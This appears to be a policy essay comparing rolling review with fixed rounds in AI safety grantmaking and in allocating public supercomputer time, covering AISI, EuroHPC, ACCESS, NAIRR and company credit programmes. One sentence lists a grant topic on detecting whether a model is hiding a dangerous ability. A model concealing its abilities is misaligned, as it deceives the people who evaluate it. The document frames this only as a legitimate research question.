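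The Transformative AI Fund took over the Long-Term Future Fund's role of supporting small, early projects, and it intends to accept applications all year. EA Funds argues that opportunities rarely arise on a schedule and that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job instead. It also expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to ask for. An annual round with an open topic could also attract such projects, but only from people ready to apply while it was open.

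The new fund hopes to avoid its predecessor's troubles by employing people full-time, since most of the earlier managers had other jobs. It has a full-time head and is hiring a second grantmaker. It also plans to publish quarterly reports, which would give donors the regular feedback that the Long-Term Future Fund had wanted rounds to provide.

The remaining difficulty is setting the bar for approval. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to justify the rest. In the earlier calculation with heavy-tailed scores like these, the best moving bar did almost as well as a round, but a funder with no bar got only about half as much. The initial $1 million would pay for ten grants of $100,000, so a few generous decisions in the first months would use up much of it. For each quarterly report, the managers could reread the period's grants and near misses together and ask whether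 they would still make the same choices.

Open Philanthropy's budget for its 2025 call was flexible, so it had much less reason to worry about running out of money. It told researchers that applying earlier would get them an earlier answer, but did not suggest that it would improve their chances. Rolling review should work this way, and a budget that can grow makes that easier.

The call also kept the effort of applying low. The funder aimed to answer the 300-word expressions of interest within two weeks and to reach a final decision about two months after the first application. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. If 400 people each spent two hours on an expression of interest and 100 of them then spent 30 hours each on a proposal, they would use 3,800 hours in total, compared with 12,000 if all 400 had written proposals. However, the 300-word limit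 favours ideas that are easy to explain.

Open Philanthropy used its published criteria to influence the mix of projects before any applications arrived. It listed 21 research areas, marked the ones it was most eager to fund and warned of a high bar for a few others, including more transparent model designs and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It also set a higher bar for new organisations than for other grants. Reviewers could then decide on each proposal separately and still steer money towards the funder's preferred areas. This works if the funder knows its preferences in advance, but it gives reviewers no guidance when six good proposals arrive on the same favoured topic.

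In the July 2026 round on grantmaking.ai, most of each application was public and anyone could comment on it. The organisers set aside $100,000 of the $1 million for the best commenters to give away, which rewarded people for sharing what they knew about an applicant. That left $900,000, enough for 18 grants of the maximum size. Three reviewers with different interests made the decisions. Applicants had to update their pages if another funder paid them while the round was open. Lightcone Commons later imported live applications from the site, so a project that received no money in July could still compete in October without its founders writing a new proposal.

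## How governments run grant competitions for AI safety research

A government department has less freedom than a philanthropy to switch from rounds to rolling review simply because its managers think that would work better. It has to treat applicants equally, publish its criteria in advance, and be able to defend its decisions to auditors and sometimes to a court. Its budget may also expire at the end of the financial year.

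### What the rules allow

In the UK, the Cabinet Office's grants standards make competition the default. A department can award a grant without one, but it has to explain in its business case why a competition would be inappropriate. The Cabinet Office defines a challenge fund as a competitive process with pre-published criteria and an assessment of quality (quoted in Civil Aviation Authority, 2025). A department could meet that definition without a single deadline by judging each application as it arrived. First-come approval fits the definition badly because order of arrival is not a measure of quality. The UK uses first-come approval where applicants only need to pass a simple test. For example, its Boiler Upgrade Scheme offers vouchers for heat pumps in order of application while the budget lasts.

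The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending from the EU budget, requires equal treatment and transparency in grants. EU institutions normally have to publish a call for proposals with its criteria and deadline, evaluate proposals against those criteria and give rejected applicants reasons. They have six months from the deadline to tell applicants the result and three more to sign agreements, with exceptions for complex projects. The regulation allows grants without a call in certain cases, such as emergencies, but applying first is not a listed case. First-come awards therefore tend to depend on a programme's own rules. WiFi4EU could give out vouchers in order of application because the 2017 law that created it provided for this.

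US federal rules require agencies to run a merit review for discretionary grants, meaning those where the agency chooses the recipients, unless a statute prohibits it. Agencies should generally keep a call open for at least 60 days. They can also accept applications without a deadline, as the NSF does in some programmes, but an agency that wants to pay whoever applies first generally needs authorisation from Congress. In 2021, Congress told the Small Business Administration to make awards from the Restaurant Revitalization Fund, a pandemic relief programme, in the order it received applications, but to give some groups priority for the first three weeks. First-come funding can still lead to disputes about fairness. In *Vitolo v. Guzman*, a restaurant owner who had lost out because of that priority won a court order protecting the restaurant's place in the queue.

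Courts mostly check whether a funder followed the law and its own published rules, and rarely whether it picked the best science. Funders can therefore easily defend decisions based on order of arrival or on scores from a round with a shared deadline. Rolling review with a changing approval threshold is harder to defend, because two equally good proposals could get different answers in March and September. A department could publish its rule for changing the threshold, but applicants might then time their proposals to suit it.

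### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds research on their risks. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, used a two-stage round. The programme opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

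| Stage | Proposals assessed | What applicants wrote | Who assessed it | Proposals left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expression of interest | 800+ | Up to 1,200 words on the problem, deliverables and budget | AISI's research sponsors | 101 |
| Full application | 101 | A full proposal and detailed budget | An independent panel, then a selection board | 60 |

The first stage, which used a short form, eliminated about 700 applicants, and the second eliminated only 41. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. A reader can judge relevance and the team's record fairly well from 1,200 words and links to five past outputs. Feasibility is harder to judge, since a flaw in an experiment may not show up until someone writes out the method.

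The timetable allowed one week for this stage. At 30 minutes per application, reading 800 applications once would take 400 hours, or a full week's work for ten people. A second reader for each application would double that. Asking everyone for a full proposal would have taken far more time.

Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to develop their proposals with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who advised on methods, risks and budgets. If each sponsor spent ten hours per proposal, sponsors would have spent about 1,000 hours on the 101 proposals, including 410 on projects that the panel or board later rejected. Their advice probably improved the winning projects, which a funder can't do if it only scores finished proposals. But working on the proposals gave sponsors a stake in the result. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could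 not sit on the final panel, to avoid advocacy bias.

AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the end of that window and 163 days after the application deadline, although winners may have heard privately earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round took 161 days. If projects lose 2% of their value for each month of delay, as in the earlier example, a 163-day wait reduces their value by about 10%, compared with less than 5% on the original timetable.

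In theory, AISI could have done better by deciding one application at a time. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bray's limit implies that a funder choosing 60 of 800 applicants with the best moving bar would lose at most 1.4% of the total quality that a round achieves. If delay loses 2% a month, a round would lose more than that in a single month. But the moving bar works this well only if the funder knows roughly what applications to expect, and AISI didn't. When applicants asked what share of them would reach the second stage, it replied that it had no historical data because this was the first round. Running a round first was a reasonable way to find out how good the field was. With 800 applications on file, AISI could set a bar for rolling review much more confidently.

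The round also made it easier to use money that arrived late, because a funder with a ranked list can fund proposals further down the list, as on Lightcone Commons. New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million by the time of the awards. If the 60 grants used all of it, they averaged about £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 grants of that size.

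The coalition ran a single competition, but each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so a proposal's chances could depend partly on which funder it suited. Companies could receive equity investment instead of a grant. AISI's *How to apply* says its funding agreement was not negotiable but that other funders might offer different terms.

### The second round that did not open

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards and promised a second round in summer 2026. AISI's *Our priority research areas* also said researchers could expect applications to reopen that summer. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic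 grant programmes. The page gave no terms for a second round.

AISI had told the 740 or so applicants it rejected that they could revise their proposals and try again in future rounds. Anyone who spent the spring doing so, perhaps while turning down other work, had nowhere to send the result. Fixed rounds help applicants plan only if the funder commits to holding them. That commitment may be hard to make for a programme that depends on a dozen or more partners and a government budget.

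### The Challenge Fund

AISI had tried open intake a few months earlier. Its first grant scheme, described in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), was a competition run with UKRI that chose 20 projects. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, offering grants of £50,000 to £200,000 from a total of £5 million. The government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025), said that successful projects would be announced within 12 weeks.

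The fund's own terms allowed for a much slower process. AISI gave itself up to 12 weeks from each submission to shortlist an expression of interest. Writing the full application with a research sponsor would typically take four to six weeks, and the final decision could take another 12. The whole process could therefore take 30 weeks, or 210 days.

Because these limits ran from each applicant's own submission, AISI appears to have reviewed proposals on a rolling basis. It did not use first-come approval, since it shortlisted proposals on merit and asked for research that would not happen without the grant. But the terms would also have allowed batch selection, because 12 weeks is long enough to collect a quarter's applications and compare them.

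AISI reported that the fund received more than a hundred applications in its first three months. If they asked for £125,000 on average, the middle of the range, funding a hundred of them would have cost £12.5 million, two and a half times the fund's budget. At that rate, the fund would have received at least 400 applications in a year for about 40 grants. Funding every good proposal from the spring could easily have used up the money before the autumn.

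The AISI Challenge Fund closed well before its original deadline. Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a copy of the official notice posted within days of the launch, gives a closing date about a year away. By 3 July, Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), the notice on the government's procurement website, gave the closing date as 1 August. The notice gives no reason for this date. The fund may have been short of money or reviewers, or AISI may have wanted to move applicants to the Alignment Project, which opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed. AISI did encourage the fund's unsuccessful applicants to try the new programme.

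Whatever the reason, a researcher who had planned to apply in October no longer could, much as under first-come approval. An open call protects later applicants only if the funder keeps it open and holds some money in reserve. AISI could have given them more certainty by announcing in March how much of the £5 million it would spend by the summer.

### Budgets that expire

The UK government's financial year ends on 31 March, and departments generally lose unspent money, although the Treasury lets them carry a limited amount forward if they declare it early enough. In the US, an agency has to commit its money before the appropriation expires, often on 30 September, but can usually make the payments over the next five years. A US agency can therefore sign a three-year grant in the last week of September, while a British department that pays researchers as they do the work has to consider which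 financial year the work will fall in.

The Alignment Project's terms fit this pattern. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while projects funded by the wider coalition could last six to 24. A four-month project starting in early December would end around the close of the financial year. AISI did not give the financial year as its reason for recommending short projects, but it said it would consider requests to start in a later one. The awards came three months late, less than six weeks before the year ended, which would have made the timing worse.

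When leftover money expires instead of carrying forward, a funder with a fixed bar loses more than one that holds a single round at the end of the year. In the twenty-applicant example, a funder with a fixed bar of 0.75 loses 0.57 points, while a single round loses only 0.05 because it rarely runs out of good projects before it runs out of money. A funder with a moving bar avoids most of the loss by becoming more lenient as the year runs out. That is the right choice if the money would otherwise expire, but it means funding projects in March that the funder would have rejected the previous June.

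Unfortunately, first-come approval appeals to officials who fear handing money back, because they can set a low standard and be sure of spending everything by the summer. Rounds can suffer when the budget calendar sets their dates, since a round rushed through before March gets fewer and weaker applications to compare.

The best evidence on year-end spending comes from US government purchasing. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week before it, and that the last week accounted for 8.7% of the year's spending. Among 686 large information technology (IT) projects, those bought in the last week had substantially lower quality ratings. The Department of Justice, which could carry over unspent IT money, had only a small rise in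 year-end IT spending, but it had too few year-end projects to show much about quality.

Grant officials face the same incentive to spend before the deadline, but they can't act on it as quickly. An agency can order computers or sign a consulting contract with a known supplier in a week, while a new research grant needs an applicant, a proposal and a review, which usually take months. Last-minute grant money is therefore more likely to go to existing grantees or to the next applicants on a ranked list, whose proposals reviewers have already read. I expect quality to fall less than in procurement, especially after a round with many good proposals just below the funding cutoff. The 4.9 figure shouldn't be applied directly to grants, and research has no ratings comparable to those for the technology projects.

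### Fairness, experience and speed

The main argument for public rounds is that they treat applicants equally. In the Alignment Project, for example, AISI gave early applications no advantage and refused late ones. If an applicant asked a useful question, AISI published the answer for everyone, without the project's details. It also considered conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards.

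These rules make favouritism harder, but outsiders still can't see why one proposal beat another. LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, received one of the 60 grants, and Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the published procedure leaves funding decisions to the selection board. A short public explanation of each award would reassure people more than a common deadline does. AISI also gave no individual feedback to the applicants it rejected at the first stage, so most couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood their proposals.

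Critics of rounds can point to signs that they favour experienced applicants. Applications came from 42 countries, but the 60 selected projects came from eight. Nobody can tell how much of this was bias without knowing how many applications each country sent and how good they were. AISI did say it was less likely to approve applicants who couldn't show they had delivered similar work. Lead applicants also needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which excluded most PhD students, although independent researchers could ask to be matched with a host.

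Payment in arrears probably matters as much. A one-year project with the average grant of £450,000 would spend £37,500 a month and wait for AISI to pay it back. A university can easily cover that, but a new organisation with no savings can't. The Challenge Fund was originally worse, because it paid researchers only after they finished. It switched to monthly payments after applicants complained.

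The rules that most favour established institutions have little to do with whether a funder uses rounds. Paying new organisations in advance, which AISI allowed only in exceptional cases, would help them more than abolishing the deadline. The round's timing did favour prepared applicants, because it was open for six weeks, mostly in August, when many academics are away. Announcing the dates in the spring would have reduced that advantage.

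The argument that rounds slow governments down is even weaker in AISI's case. The Alignment Project took 163 days from its deadline to its public awards, while the Challenge Fund's terms allowed up to 210 days from an individual application. Someone who applied to the Alignment Project on its opening day waited 205 days. Both programmes used two stages, due diligence checks and several weeks of work with a sponsor. A government that wants faster grants should first look for time savings in those steps, for instance by skipping the second stage for a £50,000 project from a university it has already checked.

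## How public computing time is allocated

Governments also support AI research with time on public supercomputers. First, someone approves a project and gives it a number of GPU-hours to use within a set period. Then, each time the project's members submit a job, which is a program to run, software called a scheduler assigns it a start time and processors.

An award of 50,000 GPU-hours over three months would keep about 23 GPUs busy day and night, but the project doesn't get 23 GPUs of its own. It might use none for five weeks, then ask for 200 at once for ten days. The award is permission to join the queue, so a computing centre can award more hours than it has. If projects typically use 80% of their awards, a centre with 720,000 GPU-hours can award 900,000 and expect all of its hours to be used.

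### What idle processors cost

A system with 1,000 GPUs has 720,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. If the centre leaves 30% of the system idle for that time while reviewers judge a funding round, it loses 216,000 GPU-hours, more than four awards of 50,000. A fund that held back 30% of its money for the same period could still spend all of it afterwards.

In the twenty-applicant example, a single round beat the best moving bar by 0.16. The weakest project the round supported averaged 0.76, so losing about a fifth of one award would cancel the round's advantage. That loss is about 4% of the machine's capacity, equivalent to leaving every processor idle for 30 hours a month.

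If the round wastes 30% of the machine's time, the centre can support three and a half projects instead of five. Assuming half an award produces half the value, the three best projects and half of the fourth-best are worth 3.12. That is more than the 2.50 from first-come approval with no bar, but less than the 3.50 from first-come approval with a low bar of 0.4, if the latter keeps the whole machine busy.

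Most rounds needn't waste nearly this much computing time. If a centre makes 12-month awards every six months, half of its projects are still running when the others finish. It can also lend reserved processors to low-priority jobs that it may stop at short notice, as long as those jobs regularly save their progress. The risk of waste is greatest when a new machine opens with no projects already running, or when many awards expire together before the next ones start.

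### The European AI Factories

EuroHPC JU uses both procedures on its supercomputers. Its AI Factories are centres that combine machines suited to AI with staff who help people use them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 19 host sites and a total of 30,324 GPUs in the systems then operating.

Applicants choose an access mode based on who they are and how much computing time they need. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets the limit for medium-sized requests at 50,000 GPU-hours, and companies that need more apply for Large Scale access. The Large Scale decision time below comes from *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a brief by the European think tank Interface. The decision times for Regular and Extreme Scale access, which serve computing projects of all kinds, come from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

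| Access mode | Main users | Length of award | How EuroHPC selects | Time to decision or access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | Small firms and start-ups new to supercomputers | 1–3 months | Basic checks, in order of arrival | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups with some experience | 1–3 months | In order of arrival | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Small firms and start-ups that need over 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Expert panel, two cut-off dates a month | 10 working days |
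| AI for Science | Academics, public bodies and firms in EU research projects | 6 months | Peer review, a cut-off date about every two months | Within 1 month of the cut-off |
| Regular | Large research projects | 12 months | Peer review, two cut-off dates a year | Within 4 months of the cut-off |
| Extreme Scale | The largest research projects | 12 months | Peer review, two cut-off dates a year | Within 6 months of the cut-off |

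Large Scale access shows that expert review in rounds can be quick. If applications arrive steadily, the average applicant waits about three weeks, one for the cut-off and two for the decision. On the same assumption, the average wait is seven months for Regular access and nine for Extreme Scale. However, a panel that meets twice a month may have only a few applications to compare each time.

Fast Lane gives out a lot of computing time for such a light process. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, its largest award would be worth $100,000. EuroHPC can tolerate some mistakes because each award ends within three months, which frees the processors. Small awards can therefore crowd out a large project only temporarily. Large Scale also has a separate call, although it draws on the same overall allowance for industry.

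That allowance is up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). EuroHPC typically controls 35–50% of each machine, and the host countries control the rest. If those percentages applied to all 30,324 GPUs, industry could have 2.3–3.3 million GPU-hours a month, enough for 46–65 of the largest Fast Lane awards. The real number would be lower, because machines need maintenance and Large Scale projects use part of the allowance.

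It is unclear whether demand comes close to this limit. The Playground call warns that heavy demand may make some parts of the machines unavailable, and advises applicants to choose from those that are free. An applicant who faces a shortage may therefore be able to use another machine instead of losing the award, which makes first-come approval less harsh than it is for a grant programme that has run out of money.

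The published totals are of little use for judging how well the fast modes work. Between December 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC JU awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of 62,000 each. A node is one computer within the system and may contain several GPUs or none. These figures combine AI with fields such as climate simulation, count hours awarded rather than hours used, and leave out rejected applications. EuroHPC JU could help by publishing refusals and unused hours for each mode, since, according to its *FAQs*, users must submit a report when an allocation ends.

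### Who can use the fast modes

Most AI safety researchers in Europe can't use Playground or Fast Lane, because both are for companies. A start-up that builds tools for testing dangerous model behaviour could get 50,000 GPU-hours in four working days. A university group doing the same work would have to use AI for Science, which has cut-off dates, and would wait about two months for access on average, including the month before the cut-off.

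*Access calls for AI Factories*, from the LUMI supercomputer centre in Finland, says access is free for small AI firms and start-ups, while other industrial users can pay for what they use. British applicants are eligible for EuroHPC time on at least some of the older machines, which matters because many AI safety organisations are in London. The United States isn't on the list of eligible countries.

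Interface concludes that the AI Factories are better placed to support public research than commercial innovation at scale. If so, EuroHPC gives its quickest decisions to the users its system suits less well. It may have good reasons, since a start-up that has to wait can turn to a commercial cloud, and research funders usually expect peer review. But those reasons don't explain why a university group with a small, low-risk request should wait two months. EuroHPC could open a version of Playground to researchers and keep peer review for larger requests.

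The science mode emphasises ethical AI, along with machine learning and large models in general. It reserves no time for safety research, so safety projects compete with every other scientific use of AI. There is no known figure for how much time they receive.

### Peer review, then a queue

For its AI for Science call, EuroHPC JU sets cut-off dates and uses peer review, but it awards computing time in the order proposals arrive rather than to the highest-scoring ones (*Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, 2025).

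Under an earlier version of the EuroHPC call, reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total to pass. EuroHPC then gave computing time to the passing proposals in order of arrival until it had used up the hours for that cut-off.

If fifteen proposals pass and there is room for ten, the ten that arrived first get the computing time, even if the other five all scored 15 out of 15. Applicants wait for a common review date, as in a funding round, but scoring above the pass mark gives them no advantage. They therefore have a reason to submit soon after the previous cut-off, even if another month of work would improve the proposal.

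Ranking proposals by score would add almost no work, because reviewers have already scored them. The difference between an 11 and a 12 may mean little, which is a good reason to draw lots among close proposals, but arrival time is no better a guide to quality than a one-point difference. If the computing hours rarely run out, the order of approval makes no practical difference.

EuroHPC also lets applications from EU-funded research projects skip the evaluation and gives them priority. It does the same in its industrial track for winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups. This avoids reviewing the same project twice. But the earlier reviewers may not have asked whether the project would use a supercomputer well, and when many projects apply for the same cut-off, little computing time could be left for applicants without EU funding.

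### American and British programmes

ACCESS, which the NSF has funded since 2022, is the main American programme for sharing research computers. Researchers receive credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines. The amount of review depends on the size of the request, and in 2025 there were four tiers.

| Tier | Maximum credits | What applicants write | Review | When they can apply |
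| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explore | 400,000 | A short overview | Staff check eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Discover | 1.5 million | One page | Staff check eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Up to three pages | Panel judges merit | Any time |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | Up to ten pages | Panel judges merit | Twice a year |

The two smallest tiers work much like first-come approval, but when a researcher tries to exchange credits for time on a popular machine, its operator can still refuse or reduce the request. ACCESS can therefore approve small projects generously and deal with shortages later, on the machines where they occur. But a researcher may receive credits quickly and then be unable to get time on the machine the project needs.

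The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, offering American researchers computing time, data and models from government and companies. Applications for the first round were due at the start of March. Only projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI could apply, but this theme included privacy and ordinary reliability as well as the severe risks that AI safety funders usually focus on. The pilot announced its first 35 projects in May.

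Later NAIRR calls covered a much wider range of AI research. The pilot reviewed full research requests in regular batches and offered smaller start-up allocations through a lighter process. There is no known breakdown of the share that went to safety projects after the first call. The change illustrates how a public programme can favour safety by limiting the topics a call covers, without changing its review procedure.

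Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GPUs, and the smaller Dawn system in Cambridge. In 2025 its Gateway route accepted applications at any time and offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours for up to three months. Larger requests went through separate calls. Unlike EuroHPC's Fast Lane, the Gateway route was open to academic researchers, so a university safety group could apply for a modest amount of computing time without waiting for a competition.

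The government gave AISI priority access to national AI computing resources, so its staff don't have to compete with outside researchers for every experiment. This helps urgent government testing, but it does little for an independent group unless AISI shares its computing time. Priority access also can't be converted into a percentage of GPU-hours, because AISI's share depends on how much it chooses to use.

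### How schedulers fill the machine

Once a centre has approved its projects, their jobs join a queue. Running jobs in order of arrival does less harm than approving projects that way, because a late job usually waits only a few more hours or days, while a late project may get no computing time. But running jobs strictly in that order can leave processors idle.

Suppose jobs will occupy 700 of a system's 1,000 GPUs for the next ten hours, and the next job in the queue needs 900. Under a strict queue, the other 300 GPUs sit idle until that job can start, which wastes 3,000 GPU-hours. Backfilling lets a smaller job run first if it won't delay the large one. A job that needs 300 GPUs for eight hours can start immediately and finish in time, which reduces the waste to 600 GPU-hours.

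Backfilling depends on users saying how long their jobs will take. Centres normally stop a job that exceeds its limit, so users tend to ask for more time than they need. If a user asks for twelve hours for a job that would finish in eight, the job can't fill a gap shorter than twelve hours.

Many centres also use fair-share priority, which moves projects down the queue if they have recently used more than their share. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, offers this formula:

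*F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*).

Here *S* is the project's assigned share of the machine and *U* is its share of recent use. Suppose two projects are each entitled to half the machine. If the first has used 75% of recent time and the second 25%, the first scores 0.35 and the second 0.71. The scheduler combines this score with others, such as how long each job has waited, so the second project's jobs will usually go first.

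Fair-share priority gives less weight to older use. If the centre sets a half-life of one week, time that a project used four weeks ago counts one-sixteenth as much as time it used today. A group can therefore run a big experiment without staying at the back of the queue for months. Fair-share priority also doesn't leave the machine idle, since a project with heavy recent use can keep running if no other project has jobs waiting.

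### Recovering unused time

Backfilling and fair-share priority help only if enough projects have work to run. When projects stop using their awards, the centre has to bring in others, and the simplest tool for this is an expiry date. A Fast Lane project that does not need its 50,000 GPU-hours loses any unused time within three months, and a centre that expects this can approve other projects in the meantime.

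A centre can also take back unused time before the award ends. Suppose a project with 50,000 GPU-hours over three months uses only 2,000 in the first month. At a steady pace, it would have used about 16,700. The centre might take back half the shortfall, about 7,300 GPU-hours, and offer it to another project.

This rule would be too harsh for some AI projects. Researchers may spend the first month cleaning data and testing code on a few processors, then need hundreds for the main experiment. If they expect to lose unused hours, they can also run pointless jobs to protect their award, which raises usage without improving the research. A centre should at least ask researchers about their plans before taking time away, and return the time later if the machine has spare capacity.

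Expiry dates can also cause a rush, much like the spending at the end of a government's financial year. If every award from a round ends on 31 August, many projects will try to use their remaining hours that month. Awards made as applications arrive start and end on different dates, which spreads demand more evenly. A centre that uses rounds can get the same benefit by staggering the start dates.

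These tools repair some approval mistakes much better than others.

| Mistake | What can help | What the centre can't recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A project gets far more time than it needs | Expiry, early recovery and awarding more hours than exist | Hours that passed while processors were idle |
| A project uses too much of the machine at once | Fair-share priority | The delay to other projects' jobs |
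| Many small jobs block a large one | A reserved start time, with backfilling | Some idle time before the large job starts |
| A weak project uses its whole award | A short award or a review before renewal | The hours already used |
| A strong project is rejected | A quick chance to reapply | The delay, or the whole project if the team gives up |

A scheduler can detect whether a project is using its processors, but this doesn't show that the experiment is worth running. A trivial study that keeps 200 GPUs busy looks better in the usage figures than an important one that pauses while researchers examine a surprising result. Centres therefore still need a sensible minimum standard for projects.

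Compute providers can make their approval standard easier to apply by giving applicants a small trial first. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025) describes preparatory awards of 200–2,500 node-hours for two or three months, allocated in about two weeks. Applicants can use these to measure how well their code runs before they ask for more. A trial won't show whether the research question matters, but it should identify projects whose poor software would waste a large award.

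### Credits from AI companies

Safety researchers can also get computing time from AI companies, usually as credits. The credits often cover models or training services that a public supercomputer doesn't provide. Like a public centre, a company can award more credits than it expects researchers to use.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, uses different procedures for smaller and larger awards. Its service, Tinker, lets researchers train open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without managing the processors. The *Tinker* announcement offered research grants starting at $5,000. The company considered applications as they arrived and aimed to reply within a week.

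Thinking Machines Lab held a round for larger safety projects, which it announced on 24 August 2026 in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. The lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Suggested topics included safeguards that survive further training and ways to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it. Applicants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary and the researchers' CVs.

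According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* instructions, the company planned to review proposals within a week of the deadline. It judged whether each proposal was relevant to safety and feasible, and whether its method was simple and general enough for others to use. For projects that test models, it also asked whether the proposed measurements captured the intended abilities.

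Someone ready to apply on the first day could therefore expect to wait 39 days for a decision, compared with about a week for a smaller grant. The credits could take another 30 days after the researcher accepted and supplied the paperwork. The wait allowed Thinking Machines Lab to compare the larger requests with one another, but the company did not promise to fund the highest scorers. Its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) leaves selection to the company's sole discretion.

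Under the company's terms, unused credits expire after 12 months, and researchers need its written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions it. The approval requirement could discourage projects that might embarrass the company, however it selects applicants. A researcher who expects results the company won't like may be better off with public computing time or money from a philanthropy.

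Small cash grants can be enough for early experiments. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes 77 such grants in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. They averaged about $650, and most paid for computing or API credits, for instance to test models or repeat earlier safety research. The whole programme cost about as much as one of Thinking Machines' largest awards.
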